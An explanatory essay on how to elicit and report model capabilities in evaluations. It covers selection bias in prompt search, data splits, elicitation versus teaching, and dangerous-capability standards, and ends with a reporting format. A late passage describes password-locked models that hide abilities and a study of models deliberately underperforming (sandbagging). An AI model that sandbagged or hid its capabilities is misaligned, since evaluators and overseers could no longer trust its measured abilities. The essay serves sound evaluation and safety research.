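*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi et al., 2024) proposes evaluating models with many instruction wordings instead of one. It recommends using a model's average score over all the wordings to measure robustness, and its score with its best wording to help developers choose a model to build on.

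A model's average score across prompts and its best score can rank models differently. Suppose Model A scores 80% with all ten prompts in a collection, while Model B scores 60% with nine and 90% with the tenth. The averages are 80% and 63%, so Model A is the better choice for users who won't tune their prompts. But Model B has the higher demonstrated capability, at 90%. If the task is writing malware, Model B is the greater concern, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

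The spread of scores also depends on which prompts are in the collection. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, cites a 2023 study in which small formatting changes to prompts with demonstrations moved the scores of some open models by up to 76 points. An evaluator who varies only the wording would miss this effect.

Optimising a prompt for each model is the best of these policies for measuring capability, and the other two are useful checks on it. The score under a shared prompt shows how much of the result came from tuning. A few paraphrases of the optimised prompt show whether the score depends on its exact wording.

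### Why the winning prompt looks better than it is

Luck usually inflates the validation score of the prompt that wins a search. Suppose an optimiser tests 32 prompts on 50 validation questions, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 70%. Each score then has a standard error of 6.5 points, and the highest of 32 independent scores is, on average, about two standard errors above the mean. The winner will therefore score about 83%, 13 points above its true accuracy. The table gives the average overstatement, in points, for other sizes of search.

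| Prompts tested | 50 validation questions | 200 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 32 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| 100 | 15 | 8 | 4 |

These figures are close to the worst case because they treat the scores as independent. In practice, evaluators test every prompt on the same questions, and the model will get a hard question wrong with most prompts. If the correlation between any two prompts' results is 0.5, the overstatement with 32 prompts and 50 questions is multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), which reduces it to about 9 points. That is still larger than most of the gains researchers report for prompt optimisation.

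An evaluator can fix this by testing the winning prompt on new questions, where its expected score is 70%. The test score is a noisy lower bound on capability, but the validation score is not, because it can easily exceed the true accuracy of every prompt in the set. The test score stops being a lower bound if anyone uses it to revise the prompt, for example by resuming the search after a disappointing result, because the test questions then serve as validation questions.

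The International Network describes tuning and reporting results on the same data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests setting aside two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the data for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali and colleagues never gave the optimisers the leaderboard's test questions. For GSM8K, the optimisers drew demonstrations from 6,725 training questions and compared prompts on another 100.

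The International Network's percentages would work poorly for a small benchmark. With 250 questions, they leave 50 to 75 for the final evaluation, so a score of 70% would have a 95% confidence interval of at least 10 points either way. Wan and colleagues instead used 20% for validation and the rest for testing, which gives a more precise final score but a less reliable choice of prompt. The International Network acknowledges that the absolute number of questions usually matters more than the percentage.

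A score needs a confidence interval even when the test set is clean. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide from ISED, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a score of 87% from another model isn't good evidence that the other model is better. If both models answered the same questions, a paired test is more sensitive than comparing their separate intervals, because it uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

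### When a prompt starts to teach

An optimised prompt can raise a score by giving the model information it didn't have. For example, a prompt that contains the answers would give almost any model a perfect score. An evaluator therefore has to exclude some prompts, but it isn't obvious which ones.

METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, distinguishes "spurious" failures from real limitations in its guidelines on elicitation. A failure is spurious if it occurs because the model lacks a fact that would be useful across tasks, such as the current date or how its tools work. The evaluator should add such facts to the prompt. If the model lacks a hint that helps only with a particular task, the failure counts as a real limitation. Evaluators can tell the two apart by considering whether one piece of text, included in every prompt, would fix the problem.

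By this criterion, telling a model to put its final answer at the end is elicitation, while FLARE's list of comments to "memorize" with their labels is teaching. GEPA's rule that certain database passwords must have 16 to 128 characters is also teaching, since it applies to one kind of resource. But an engineer could look the rule up in the documentation, so a company choosing a coding assistant might reasonably allow it in the prompt.

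Demonstrations are harder to classify, because a bootstrapped demonstration can add information even though the model wrote the reasoning in it. On *web_of_lies*, the winning demonstrations showed a line-by-line method and got PaLM 2 to use it consistently. This looks like elicitation, because the model had already used the method successfully on some puzzles. On the flower-identification task Iris, however, the correct labels gave the model information about how petal measurements relate to species in that dataset. Llama-3-8B's score of 94% with those demonstrations shows that it can learn the pattern from examples, but not that it already knew how to identify the flowers.

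Both abilities are worth measuring, but the evaluator has to choose which one the score should represent. A second criterion from METR's guidelines helps with this choice. It treats a failure of disposition, such as refusing or giving up early, as spurious only if an attentive person without expertise in the subject could notice and correct it. The evaluator can similarly ask whether a non-expert could have written the prompt. If only a virologist could have written the instructions, the score measures what the model can do with a virologist's help.

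When it is unclear whether some material belongs in a prompt, the evaluator can run the test with and without it. If accuracy is 80% with a solution method in the prompt and 55% without it, reporting both scores is better than arguing over which is the model's real capability. Readers can then decide whether the people they have in mind would know the method.

### Elicitation in dangerous-capability tests

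For dangerous capabilities, the prompts an evaluator may use should depend on what an attacker could do. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers of general-purpose AI models who sign it to use "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors and the tools and surrounding software that the model will probably have in use. An attacker can combine a detailed instruction with demonstrations, so an evaluation that uses only one would usually fall short of this standard.

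The code also describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations and requires enough computing power for long runs and repeats. Evaluators must also have engineering support to find bugs and refusals that could artificially lower scores.

The UK's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, recommends a suitable baseline, a pilot study and precautions against leaking test data into the search. Its researchers report failed techniques as well as successful ones so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. The institute cites research suggesting that elicitation can improve performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. That figure covers tools and agent software as well as prompts, so it doesn't show how much a better instruction or set of demonstrations would add.

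METR has the most detailed procedure. The evaluator first improves the model's performance on a development set, fixing all the spurious failures and trying to fix the most important real ones. On the test set, the evaluator fixes only spurious failures. For example, if a bug cuts off the task instructions, the evaluator can fix the bug and rerun the task, continue from that point, or count the run as a success.

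If evaluators count a repaired run as a success, the score is no longer strictly a lower bound, because the model might have failed later for another reason. METR accepts this because it wants to estimate what a model could do after moderate further work, without doing all of that work. At the end, evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and ideally a second team tries to find one. METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", and had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published them.

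The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation details that developers report with the EU's requirements. It notes that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results from five attempts per question in some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These details help readers judge how much computation the model could use, but not how hard the developer looked for better instructions or demonstrations.

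An evaluator can check an elicitation method on a model whose true ability is known. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt and Roger, 2024) describes models trained to hide some of their abilities unless the prompt contains a password. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so the gap between that score and the best score without the password measures how much the elicitation method misses.

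Greenblatt and Roger found that fine-tuning a model on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to fully recover an ability hidden behind a password. Fine-tuning on one hidden ability could also unlock others, including some locked with different passwords. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so these results don't show that the same demonstrations would work in a prompt. Greenblatt and Roger say that simple prompting often fails to elicit a model's full capabilities, and warn that fine-tuning may also be unreliable when good demonstrations aren't available. That could happen if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the demonstrations.

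Password-locked models may also be too easy a test of an elicitation method. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform, cautions that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than a model that hides its abilities because of its own goals or reasoning. A method that fails on a password-locked model is clearly inadequate, but one that succeeds could still fail on a model that is trying to look weaker.

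### A format for reporting results

A useful report would give the two-by-two grid at several values of k, with a confidence interval for each score. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for one model and 1,000 test questions. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Demonstrations | Seed instruction | Optimised instruction | Added by the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 ± 3 | 70 ± 3 | 10 ± 3 |
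| 3 | 70 ± 3 | 76 ± 3 | 6 ± 3 |
| 10 | 72 ± 3 | 76 ± 3 | 4 ± 3 |
| 50 | 71 ± 3 | 74 ± 3 | 3 ± 3 |

The interaction at any k is the last column's value at that k minus its value at k = 0, so here it goes from −4 to −6 to −7. An evaluation with only the seed instruction would have understated this model's capability by at least 16 points, and optimising only the instruction would still have missed 6. Evaluators should take the main reported score from the cell with the highest validation score, because picking the highest test score would bring back the selection bias.

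The evaluator should publish the following with the grid:

- the number of prompts each search tried, the number of validation questions, and the model that wrote the instructions
- the final prompts and the source of the demonstrations
- the model version, reasoning effort, output limit and tools
- the scoring method and the percentage of answers it couldn't read
- the scores from at least three repeats of each search, since the intervals in the table reflect only the choice of test questions

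Some details of an evaluation may be unsafe to publish. ISED recommends withholding those that would help people misuse a model, and sharing them only with trusted bodies such as government institutes. An evaluator who can't publish a prompt for a bioweapons test can still publish the budget and the number of demonstrations, and usually the scores.

The amount of computation is reasonable for questions with short answers. Filling the table would take one search for an instruction and six for demonstrations (three values of k under each instruction). With 32 prompts and 50 validation questions per search, running every search three times would take 33,600 answers. Testing the results would take another 22,000, with three repeats for everything except the seed prompt without demonstrations, which needs only one test.

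For long agent tasks, the full grid may be too expensive. A reasonable minimum is to run all four cells at one value of k. If even that is too expensive, the evaluator can split one search budget between instructions and demonstrations, as Wan and colleagues did, and report the test score as a lower bound for the prompts and budget used.
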